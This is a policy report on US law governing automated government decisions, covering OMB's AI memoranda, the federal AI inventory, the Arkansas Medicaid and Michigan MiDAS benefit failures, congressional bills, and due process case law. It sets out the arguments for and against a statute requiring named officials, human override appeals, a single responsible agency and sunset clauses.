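# Statutory rules for automated government decisions: named officials, human appeal, a single responsible agency and expiry dates

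## Automated government decisions and the law that applies to them

A government makes an individual decision when it applies the law to a particular person or firm, for example by granting a pension, refusing a visa, assessing a tax bill or moving a prisoner to a stricter wing. Officials used to make these decisions by reading a file. Software now prepares many of them and makes some on its own, and legislatures, courts and agencies are still working out which rules apply to its use.

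The Administrative Procedure Act, the US federal statute on how agencies must act, distinguishes rules, which set policy for the future, from adjudications, which settle how the law applies in a given case. No federal statute defines an automated decision, as Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman point out in *United States* (2026), a chapter on American administrative law. In this report, an automated decision is one that takes effect without an official judging the individual case. Where software scores, drafts or recommends and an official formally decides, the software provides decision support.

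The Social Security Administration, which runs the main federal disability programmes, has used decision support for years. One of its models picks out claims that look likely to succeed and already have the necessary evidence on file, and moves them to a fast track called Quick Disability Determination. At first, both an examiner and a medical expert had to approve each claim, but under rules revised in 2010, the examiner can grant it without the expert. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report that the agency also used AI to move appeals that were more likely to succeed up the queue, and withheld the probabilities from the people deciding the cases to avoid swaying them.

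Software that "supports" a decision can still limit how an official makes it. Disability examiners decide claims themselves, but they must also work through a program called eCAT, which takes them through the five legal steps of a claim screen by screen and generates the official explanation of the result. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the agency changed the program so that examiners could no longer base a decision on one particular rule, although nobody had amended the regulation.

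In Australia's aged-care system, human assessors collect the facts about an elderly person and a tool uses those facts to assign a funding class, which the assessors cannot override, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The classification is an automated decision because no official judges the case, even though a person collects the information.

### Kinds of software

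Fixed-rule software applies rules that people have written, such as flagging a case when recorded wages exceed a limit. A learned model finds a pattern in past cases and applies it to new ones, usually by giving each a score. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the financial markets, uses one to sort investment advisers' annual filings into high, medium and low priority for investigation. Generative models produce text, images or code in response to a request. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, distinguishes them from other AI by this ability to create new content.

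When a government decision goes wrong, it matters to the person affected whether the agency relied on an ordinary database query or an AI model. Staff can trace the query step by step, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), but a model's reasons for suggesting a denial or an investigation are harder to explain or reproduce.

The difference also determines which federal instructions apply. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the President, issued a memorandum on agency AI in April 2025. The memorandum counts even a very simple learned model as AI but excludes any system whose behaviour depends only on rules that people wrote. A program that stops thousands of payments using a hand-written formula is therefore not AI under that definition, even though it makes automated decisions.

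### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a woman lives on a monthly disability payment. One federal agency keeps a database of wages, and a fixed rule flags her because somebody else's wages have appeared under her name. A second agency's machine-learning model scores the flag for likely fraud. A third agency, which pays the benefit, has set its software to stop any payment whose score passes a threshold. Her score passes it, so the payment stops and the agency sends her a letter drafted by a generative model.

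This is a cross-agency chain, a decision built from data, scores or flags that several agencies or contractors supply in turn. Staff at the first agency can truthfully say that they only reported a match, staff at the second that they only scored it, and staff at the paying agency that they only applied the score. If a clerk at the paying agency had clicked "approve" on each payment stop, the system would formally count as decision support, though the woman might never have noticed the difference.

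### Where the rules come from

A statute is a law that the legislature passes, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under authority from a statute. Before issuing a regulation, an agency in the United States normally has to publish a draft, take comments from the public and answer the important ones.

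An executive memorandum is an instruction from the executive to its own agencies, and the executive can change or withdraw it without the legislature. The 2025 memorandum, which sets minimum safeguards for the riskier uses of AI, replaced one that the previous administration had issued in March 2024. Such memoranda bind agencies, but Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman note that they give citizens no way to enforce them. The legislature can also write an executive instruction into statute. A 2020 executive order first required agencies to list their uses of AI, and in December 2022 Congress made that duty law in the Advancing American AI Act.

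Congress typically gives the power to decide to an office-holder, such as the head of an agency, who delegates it by letting subordinates exercise it. Delegation normally ends with a person, so when software alone stops a payment, it is not obvious who legally made the decision.

A person who disagrees with a decision usually starts with an internal appeal, which asks the agency to reconsider. In 2016 the Social Security Administration received more than 2.5 million disability claims, and claimants appealed in 700,000 cases. Judicial review comes later and is narrower. A court checks whether the agency acted lawfully and can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The court generally works from the agency's own record of the case. Talbert worries about programs like eCAT because a line of reasoning that the software closed off never enters that record, so the judge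 has no reason to ask about it.

Due process is the constitutional guarantee that government will follow fair procedures before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property, and many benefits count as property. It requires notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. Courts decide how much of each a person gets by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required an evidentiary hearing before officials cut off welfare. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability insurance benefits after giving notice and a chance to reply in writing, with the hearing held afterwards.

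If the woman in the invented case receives disability insurance, the Constitution allows the agency to stop her payment before a full hearing, as long as it first gives her notice and a chance to answer. *The Algorithm Said No*, The Contrarian's commentary on automated denials, cites a narrower statute that also helps her. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 bars agencies from cutting anyone off based on a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. A fraud score is a poor substitute for that check because it estimates how likely the flag is to be right and adds no new fact about whose wages they were.

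On these facts, the paying agency has probably broken the law, because the letter arrived at the same time the payments stopped. However, the mistake is in another agency's database.

### What the federal inventory counts

Nobody knows how many decisions resemble hers. The closest available count is the federal inventory of AI uses, which doesn't count individual decisions.

OMB published the consolidated inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 high-impact, the memorandum's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. They apply the label unevenly. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses, the Justice Department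 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). The inventory omits the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any AI at other agencies that is part of a national security system.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts growth in reported AI uses since 2024 at 105 per cent, measured against 1,757 uses that year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a figure of nearly 70 per cent, which fits the fuller 2024 total of 2,133. Part of even that smaller rise came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much; it had begun to list research projects it previously left out.

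The figure of 1,818 is also less certain than it looks, because it includes entries with no listed stage. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount of OMB's file by the online data register AI Analytics, lists 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots, or 1,480 together. Another 1,479 uses were still in pre-deployment and agencies had retired 314. The remaining 338 entries have no listed stage, and the count reaches 1,818 only if they are added to the deployed uses and pilots. The recount agrees with Brookings' independent finding that nearly 60 per cent of the entries with a known stage were pilots or had not reached deployment.

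Each entry in the inventory is a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or provide the public with a benefit. The agency reports the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its stage, the vendor and whether it is high-impact. For deployed high-impact uses, the form also covers testing, monitoring and appeals. No field records how many people the system affects or how many decisions it makes. The written descriptions don't supply these figures either, since they typically run to a single sentence, according to Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026).

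One entry can therefore stand for a prototype that has never been used on a real case or a system that handles a million cases. The Social Security Administration, which handles millions of disability claims, has 33 entries, while NASA, which pays no disability benefits, has nearly thirteen times as many. A good share of the list has little to do with decisions about individuals. Sanders and Schneier counted 70 uses for translation, including a tool that helps border officers when no interpreter is available. They also found a planned system for predicting which new prisoners will misbehave. The high-impact label doesn't show whether a decision is automated, because OMB applies it whether or not a human oversees the decision.

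The inventory also leaves out fixed-rule software, which falls outside the definition of AI no matter how many payments it stops. Agencies report their own uses, and some are unsure what to include. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, had omitted several AI tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. Brookings says the list also does not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed inside agencies.

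The agencies would report little about the invented case. The wage database would not appear, because its flag follows a fixed rule. The paying agency could report its letter drafting as one line in a collective list, which OMB allows for twenty everyday uses, including first drafts of documents. The second agency's model would get a single entry of its own, whether it had scored one flag or every flag in the country. No part of the form would connect the database, the letters and the model.

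### The four proposed duties

One proposal is a federal statute that would set four requirements for decisions like this. A named official, an identified office-holder, would be legally answerable for the decision to stop the woman's payment. She could bring an override appeal, in which a human would examine her case afresh and could restore the payment, rather than just running the same flag through the same model again. One of the three agencies would be the owning agency, responsible for explaining the stop to her, correcting the error wherever in the chain it arose, and answering for the result. A sunset clause would end the legal authority to stop payments in this way on a set date unless Congress voted to renew it (reauthorisation).

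## The case for a statute with four duties

A clerk who stops a disability payment can check the claimant's payslips, see that the disputed wages belong to somebody else and restart the payment. If the clerk refuses, a supervisor can step in, and the agency can dismiss a clerk who keeps making the same mistake. Supporters of a statute argue that automation removes the clerk without putting anyone else in the same position. The woman in the invented case has no official to persuade, and a member of Congress who takes up her complaint has none to question. The supporters conclude that the law must put an official back into the decisions that agencies automate.

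Supporters want a statute because a later president could withdraw the 2025 memorandum. The memorandum also leaves out fixed-rule software and gives claimants no rights they can enforce. Congress could pass a law that covers any software used to decide cases and that claimants can rely on in court.

### Conservative and civil-liberties arguments

The conservative case for the statute is about who controls the bureaucracy. The Washington Examiner op-ed of 3 September 2026 accepts President Trump's complaint that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, but objects to part of the remedy. The administration has tried to shrink the bureaucracy and speed it up while increasingly automating it, and according to the headline, AI is making it "unfireable". A new president can replace the head of an agency and, with more difficulty, some of the staff. If the agency's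 working rules are inside a model, the new people may not know which rules to change.

Whitehead and Whitehead (2026), in *AI Authoritarianism*, a commentary in the right-wing magazine The New American, argue that the bureaucracy will survive the removal of officials who can question or refuse an order, but will lose its restraints. Schneier on Security's *AI and Civil Service Purges* makes a similar argument from outside conservative politics. A president's sweeping order often has no real effect until civil servants change what they do, so a large and stable workforce slows abrupt changes in a way that software does not.

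The op-ed objects that bureaucrats are too hard to dismiss, but Whitehead and Whitehead value officials who can say no, and saying no is easier for somebody with a secure job. A statute that names an official would have to settle who can dismiss that person and on what grounds.

Legal aid lawyers and civil-liberties groups focus on the claimant's due process right to notice and a hearing. Neither is worth much if the notice can't explain the result and the person conducting the hearing can't change it. In June 2026, Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, testified more generally to a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong and clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*).

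Upturn, a research and advocacy group, welcomed the discrimination testing proposed in a draft of an earlier OMB memorandum, but objected that agencies would have significant leeway to waive the minimum safeguards. This objection supports a statute only if Congress writes fewer exceptions than OMB did, and the bills Congress has considered so far also contain waivers and exemptions.

### Arkansas and Michigan

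Algorithms in at least a dozen states wrongly took help away from thousands of people who relied on disability benefits, according to *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the federal bill of that name. The benefits came through Medicaid, the health insurance that states run with federal money for people on low incomes. In at least one state, applicants who asked how officials had calculated their benefits learned that the formula was a trade secret.

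Arkansas is the best-known of these cases. Its Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. The state's Department of Human Services then kept the visits but used an algorithm to sort people into groups based on the nurse's answers to a questionnaire. Each group had fixed hours, and the nurse could no longer give people more when she saw they needed it. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

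Kevin De Liban, then a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, found mistakes once he could examine how the system worked. An assessor had recorded that one client had no foot problems because the foot had been amputated. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly by lowering them.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. In May 2018 a trial judge barred its use until the department adopted it properly. Both rulings depended on the department's public notice of the new rule, not on the algorithm's accuracy. The notice had not told people that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement, so they had no fair chance to comment on the change. The second ruling came more than two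 years after the cuts began and left the state free to try again with a better notice.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff. The system, built by private contractors, compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records and issued fraud accusations. It often spread a worker's pay evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had earned it all before losing a job could appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

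When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. People had a right to appeal, but many didn't know about the accusation until the deadline had passed.

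The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and concluded that 85 per cent of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone were wrong, or about 34,000. Employees had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The lower error rate supports putting people back into the process, although the cases may have differed in other ways. But nearly 10,000 people were falsely accused even though an employee was involved, and a law that covered only fully automated decisions would not have applied to their cases.

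Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and the agency settled in early 2017. It agreed to finish reviewing the automated findings, repay people it had wrongly accused and have employees make any future fraud findings. The state legislature also banned fraud findings based solely on a mismatch identified by a computer. In a separate lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations, and the state agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after MiDAS began.

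Supporters of a statute take two lessons from this history. Courts and settlements eventually provided remedies, but people on low incomes lost care or wages while they waited. Each remedy also applied to only one agency in one state, so another agency could buy similar software without having to appoint anyone to answer for it.

### What Congress has drafted

The *Transparent Automated Governance Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, contains part of one of the four duties, the appeal to a human who can override an automated decision. Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2023 with the Republicans Mike Braun and James Lankford. It would have required the Office of Management and Budget to tell agencies how to notify people about automated systems and how to let them appeal.

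Its scope is wider than the 2025 memorandum's. It covers systems that "determine or substantially influence" critical decisions on matters such as healthcare, housing, public assistance and asylum, so it includes decision support. It also covers software that relies on data about particular people, whether or not the software uses AI, which would include the wage check in the invented case. A score can itself count as a critical decision if it affects someone's access to a benefit. The second agency, which scored the flag for fraud, could therefore have duties of its own.

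The appeal is limited. OMB's guidance would have to set up an appeals process for people harmed "as a direct result" of an automated system, and a claimant may struggle to prove that link without seeing how the system works. Under a separate paragraph, agencies "should" offer review by a human, independent of the automated process, only "as appropriate", and the text doesn't give the reviewer the power to replace the result. Agencies would have to follow the guidance only as far as they could without issuing new regulations, and many existing appeal procedures are in regulations.

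The bill doesn't require a named official or a single responsible agency. Its sunset clause would do the opposite of what supporters want, because the whole Act would expire after ten years, including its notices and appeals, while agencies would keep whatever power they had to automate decisions.

The committee approved the bill by ten votes to one. Four Republicans voted for it, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, voted against. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 because it expected existing orders and memoranda to meet most of the requirements. The bill's main effect would have been to keep those safeguards in place if a later administration withdrew the orders and memoranda.

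Clay Higgins, a Republican, sponsored the House version with members of both parties. "I don't trust the government, and I don't trust AI," he said, according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses*. Neither version reached a vote of its full chamber. The Senate bill was placed on the calendar in August 2023, the last step listed in LegiScan's *TAG Act Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023). The House bill went to committee that December and stayed there, according to Congress Docket's *Transparent Automated Governance Act*.

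Peters tried a different approach in 2024 with Thom Tillis, a Republican. The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), S. 4495, was mainly about how agencies buy and manage AI. As introduced, it required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up a governance board under its deputy head. An agency that failed to do so within 120 days could not develop or buy AI. The officer would be responsible for AI across a whole department, but the bill would not make anyone answerable for a specific system, such as the one that stopped a particular woman's payment.

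For high-risk uses, the Chief AI Officer would decide how much human involvement a decision needed, and staff would be trained on when to disregard or reverse the software's output. The bill doesn't give individuals a right to appeal, but it treats the denial of a benefit to an eligible person as an "adverse incident", which the agency and the supplier would have to report to each other. OMB would ensure that agencies shared information about such incidents. That might help an agency find an incorrect record in another agency's database, but no agency would have to explain the whole decision to the claimant.

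The bill's expiry dates apply to two experimental purchasing programmes and a reporting requirement. Its waivers come closest to the proposed sunset. An agency head could excuse a system from the checks required before use, but would have to tell Congress within 15 days, and the waiver would end after a year. The agency head could then renew it without a vote in Congress.

In a statement published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, supported the bill because it would put transparency and risk evaluation into law. The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 16 December 2024, the last action recorded in Congress Docket's *PREPARED for AI Act*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended less than three weeks later.

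Several bills from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this subject. The Eliminating BIAS Act, which two Democrats reintroduced in early 2026, would require agencies that use AI to have a civil-rights office with technical staff, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies to combat discrimination*. The office would look for bias in a system and report to Congress, a different job from reopening one person's case. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which mainly polices businesses, to require impact assessments of automated decision systems. AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* describes a bill that would let individuals sue, which neither of Peters's bills would have done.

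Two other proposals show where Congress has put more of its effort. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, is mostly about AI developers and research. For the government's own use of AI, it would have GAO evaluate adoption, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. On 2 December 2026, three House Democrats introduced the Patients Before Algorithms Act, which would require human review when AI denies a health insurance claim. That bill is aimed at private insurers, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service, so it would not help the woman in the invented case.

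### After the November 2026 elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Both of Peters's bills have already lapsed this way once, so they have no formal standing.

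The new majority helps in one way, because a Democrat will replace Paul as chair of the committee responsible for the 2023 bill. Paul has held that post since January 2025 and cast the only vote against the bill. But the bills are losing their sponsors. Peters and Tillis announced in 2025 that they would not run again, and Braun has already left the Senate.

A new bill would still need Republican votes. It normally takes 60 senators to end debate and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, so President Trump would probably have to sign it. Lankford's and Higgins's support for the earlier bills suggests that some Republicans would vote for a new one, at least for notices and appeals. An expiry date on the power to automate would put more pressure on agencies, and there has been no comparable vote on one.

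Incoming Democrats have promised investigations into many technology issues, including agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Lau and colleagues report that some future committee leaders oppose a single select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Those divisions could affect a statute covering benefits, visas, taxes and policing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the Great American AI Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress split the four duties in the same way, it might pass the easiest ones and drop the rest.

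### Four model clauses

Supporters want to keep the duties together because each depends on the others. The clauses below put them in plain words, and the time limits are only examples. The named official comes first:

> The head of an agency must name one official for each system that makes automated decisions. The official must have the power to change the system or switch it off. Every decision letter must give the official's name and office. If the post is vacant for more than 30 days, the agency must stop using the system until somebody fills the post.

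This clause gives Congress and the courts somebody to question, but the official will only know about mistakes that people report. In Michigan, an official could have looked at the number of fraud findings and concluded that MiDAS was good at catching fraud. Successful appeals would have shown that the findings were wrong. The statute therefore needs an appeal in which a reviewer looks at the facts:

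> Anyone harmed by an automated decision may appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must examine the evidence afresh, must not presume that the system was right and may replace its result. Rerunning the case through the same system does not count as an appeal. The right to appeal also applies when an official approved the system's recommendation.

The last sentence covers decision support, including cases such as the Michigan findings in which employees took part. It also stops an agency from avoiding the law by having a clerk click "approve". However, an appeal corrects only one case. A reviewer can clear one worker of fraud while the software keeps spreading other people's wages over three months, so supporters want the named official to have the power to stop the software.

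In the invented case, the reviewer would face another problem. The paying agency can restore the woman's payment, but the wrong wages are in another agency's database, and next month's check may stop the payment again. The owning-agency clause addresses this:

> When several agencies or contractors supply data, scores or flags for a decision, the agency that acts on them is responsible for the result. It must explain the whole decision to the person affected, hear the appeal and correct any error. An agency that supplied a wrong record must correct it within 30 days of the responsible agency's request.

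The paying agency would be responsible for the woman's case because it stopped her payment. She would have one place to complain, and the agency's named official could not send her to the other two. Without the clause's last sentence, the agency would be answerable for records it had no power to change.

The sunset clause is meant to make Congress look at the results:

> An agency's authority to make a class of decisions with an automated system ends after five years unless Congress renews it by statute. One year before the authority is due to end, the agency must report how many decisions the system made, how many people appealed and how often reviewers changed the result. If the authority ends, officials must make the decisions, and nobody may lose a benefit because of the change.

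Unlike the ten-year limit in the 2023 bill, the expiry clause ends the power to automate and leaves the safeguards in place. It would also produce numbers that the federal inventory doesn't collect. Those numbers come from the other duties. Without appeals, Congress would have no record of reviewers' corrections, and without a single responsible agency, each participant could report only its own part of the chain. A rival proposal would have Congress approve individual systems before agencies use them, but supporters of expiry dates prefer to judge a system on its record.

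The return to human decisions would be the hardest part of this clause to carry out. Michigan's agency had cut about a third of its staff when it introduced MiDAS, and an agency like that couldn't quickly go back to deciding cases by hand. Congress would then have to renew the authority or accept long delays in payments, whatever the report had found. To make expiry a real option, the statute would also have to require agencies to keep enough trained staff, and Congress would have to pay for them.

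## The case for executive guidance and existing administrative law

A law that switches off an agency's software on a fixed date, or whenever a post stays vacant too long, could delay payments Congress wanted to protect. Opponents also doubt that a new statute is necessary. An OMB memorandum already sets out how agencies must test and supervise AI, and people can already challenge government decisions under the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act.

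The opponents have different priorities. The Trump administration, which has worked through executive instructions, wants agencies to adopt AI faster. In the White House (2025) announcement of the memorandum, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow progress largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Legal scholars who defend existing law care more about whether software makes fewer mistakes than officials and whether courts can deal with the mistakes that remain.

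### What the 2025 memorandum requires

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

The fraud model in the invented case would almost certainly count as high-impact. OMB presumes AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for detecting benefit fraud or deciding whether somebody remains eligible. An agency can depart from the presumption, but an official must notify its Chief AI Officer in writing.

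Before using the model, the agency would have to test it under conditions that reflected real cases. If the vendor refused to share the code or data, staff could run sample cases through the model and check the scores. The agency would also have to write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, benefits and costs, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who had not helped develop the model would review the assessment, and an official would sign to accept the risk. That official is the closest thing in the memorandum to a named official, but the memorandum does not require the agency to give the woman the official's name.

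Once the model was running, the agency would have to monitor it for harmful effects, train the staff who used its scores, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, take feedback from the public. It would also have to give people affected by the model's decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate", and it could use an existing appeals process. OMB does not require the reviewer to examine the evidence afresh, so one who only checked that the model had worked as designed might satisfy the memorandum, although supporters of a statute would call that a rerun.

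A Chief AI Officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system by finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The waiver must be recertified every year, and the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, a new requirement in 2025 according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where they can.

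Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared M-25-21 with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, to which Friedler had contributed, and found that most of the structure had survived. They think this continuity shows that the basic approach has so far avoided becoming a partisan fight. However, the new version dropped the duties to notify people whom an AI system had negatively affected and to maintain ways of opting out, both of which had lasted little more than a year. The loss of notice also weakens human appeal, since people who don't know that a model scored them are unlikely to challenge the score.

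### Changes since April 2025

No later OMB memorandum appears to have changed the seven practices. M-26-04, from December 2025, is about buying large language models. Agencies must write into their contracts that the models will give truthful and politically neutral answers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The memorandum will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. An executive instruction can therefore expire too, but the executive decides whether to renew it.

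In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. Agencies don't have to reissue older documents, according to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), so the order leaves M-25-21 in place. The November elections didn't end any executive instructions either, but in *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker expects the new committee chairs to ask how agencies decide which systems are high-impact.

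A new interpretation from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, may matter more than any of these documents. On 27 August 2026, OPM advised agencies on when AI is a "principal basis" for a hiring decision. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM generally doesn't count the AI's output as a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and then decides. If the official only approves the output, the use is high-impact.

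The advice covers only hiring, but the same reading would help the woman in the invented case if a clerk had clicked "approve" without looking at her wages, because the fraud model would still be high-impact. If clerks were supposed to check the wages every time, the agency could argue that the model was no longer high-impact and that the seven practices did not apply. Her protection would then depend on how carefully the clerks checked.

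### Comparing software with the officials it replaces

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has made one of the fullest arguments that existing law can cope with automation. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) begins with the weaknesses of human decision-makers. Officials get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and disability decisions differ markedly from one official to the next. At the Social Security Administration, some adjudicators grant benefits in 10 per cent of their cases and others in 90 per cent, according to *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024).

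Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that an algorithm could cut the jailing of defendants awaiting trial by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. In another study, a model for choosing which factories to inspect could have raised the number of water polluters found by up to 600 per cent. Both figures are estimates rather than results from agencies that adopted the software, but they make it hard to assume that keeping a human in charge is safer.

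An agency should therefore compare a tool with the process it would replace. It first needs enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to express mathematically, and plenty of data that represent the people the system will be used to assess. Then it should ask whether the software would be more accurate, faster, cheaper or more consistent than its staff, and whether some groups would do worse. The software doesn't have to be perfect. A chatbot with obvious faults may still be an improvement if the alternative is waiting for hours on the telephone.

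Michigan's MiDAS would have done badly in such a comparison, because its fully automated fraud findings were wrong far more often than those involving employees. But the agency worked out those error rates only after accusing tens of thousands of people. Coglianese and Lai offer only advice, which an agency in a hurry can ignore.

M-25-21 requires part of the comparison, because an impact assessment must compare a system's expected benefits with existing agency processes. Friedler and Selbst point out that the 2024 version went further, saying the analysis should demonstrate that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives. OMB removed that wording, and Friedler and Selbst aren't sure whether OMB wanted to weaken the requirement or just shorten the document.

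Coglianese and Lai then find no general legal barrier to an agency choosing software when it performs better. Congress can delegate power only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and they argue that an algorithm easily satisfies this because somebody has to define its goal with mathematical precision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a state supreme court allowed a judge to consider an algorithm's risk score at sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence. Coglianese and Lai think even a system with no human involved could be lawful if officials developed it responsibly.

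This argument shows that courts will probably let agencies automate, but not whether courts will correct the mistakes, which a claimant needs to know. Coglianese and Lai themselves expect people who allege discrimination by an algorithm to face "an uphill climb", partly because the weight a machine-learning model gives to race isn't visible. Supporters of a statute could cite the same analysis as evidence that existing law protects agencies more than claimants.

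### Notice, hearings and the invented case

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court required New York City to hold a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing. Officials must tell recipients the reasons for the cut and let them give evidence in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial decision-maker must then decide based on the evidence from the hearing and explain the decision.

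*Mathews v. Eldridge* gave disability insurance recipients less protection. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's benefits after reading his medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire, and the Court let them hold the hearing afterward. It weighed his loss, the risk of a mistake, how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of earlier hearings. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, the Court considered medical reports fairly reliable, and earlier hearings would have been expensive.

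The woman in the invented case lives on her payment, so she stands to lose more than the Court assumed people in Eldridge's position would. If the payment came from Supplemental Security Income, the federal programme for disabled and elderly people with little money, her case would look more like *Goldberg*.

The risk of a mistake is also greater. Eldridge's doctors had at least examined him, whereas nobody has asked the woman whether she earned the wages recorded under her name. Even a simple safeguard, such as a letter to her or a call to the employer, would prevent many mistakes.

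Agency staff would have to read the replies, and the agency would pay some ineligible people for a few more weeks and might never recover that money. These burdens are modest compared with the loss of her income. A court would probably require the agency to give her notice and a chance to reply before it stopped the payment, followed by a full hearing if she still disagreed.

The error rate could change that result, because the Court considers how a procedure works in most cases, not just in the one before it. If the software wrongly stopped 5 payments in every 100, a judge might accept a written reply as enough. If it were wrong 85 times in 100, as MiDAS was, the argument for an earlier hearing would be much stronger. But a claimant starting a lawsuit doesn't have the records needed to calculate the rate, because the agency controls them.

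Coglianese and Lai use the same test to defend automation. Any reduction in mistakes or costs counts in software's favour, and they suggest that due process might eventually require agencies to use it. They also doubt that due process always requires a human decision-maker. Under *Mathews*, the woman might therefore get an opportunity to respond but not an override appeal.

The Supreme Court approved a crude form of automated reasoning in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), when it upheld a grid that the Social Security Administration used to decide disability claims. An adjudicator established the facts about a claimant's disability and past work, then read the result off the grid. Engstrom explains that the grid was lawful because the agency had taken public comments on it and claimants could present evidence about themselves before anyone applied it. By the same logic, an agency could use a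 formula to stop payments, but it would have to let a recipient show that wages attributed to her were not hers.

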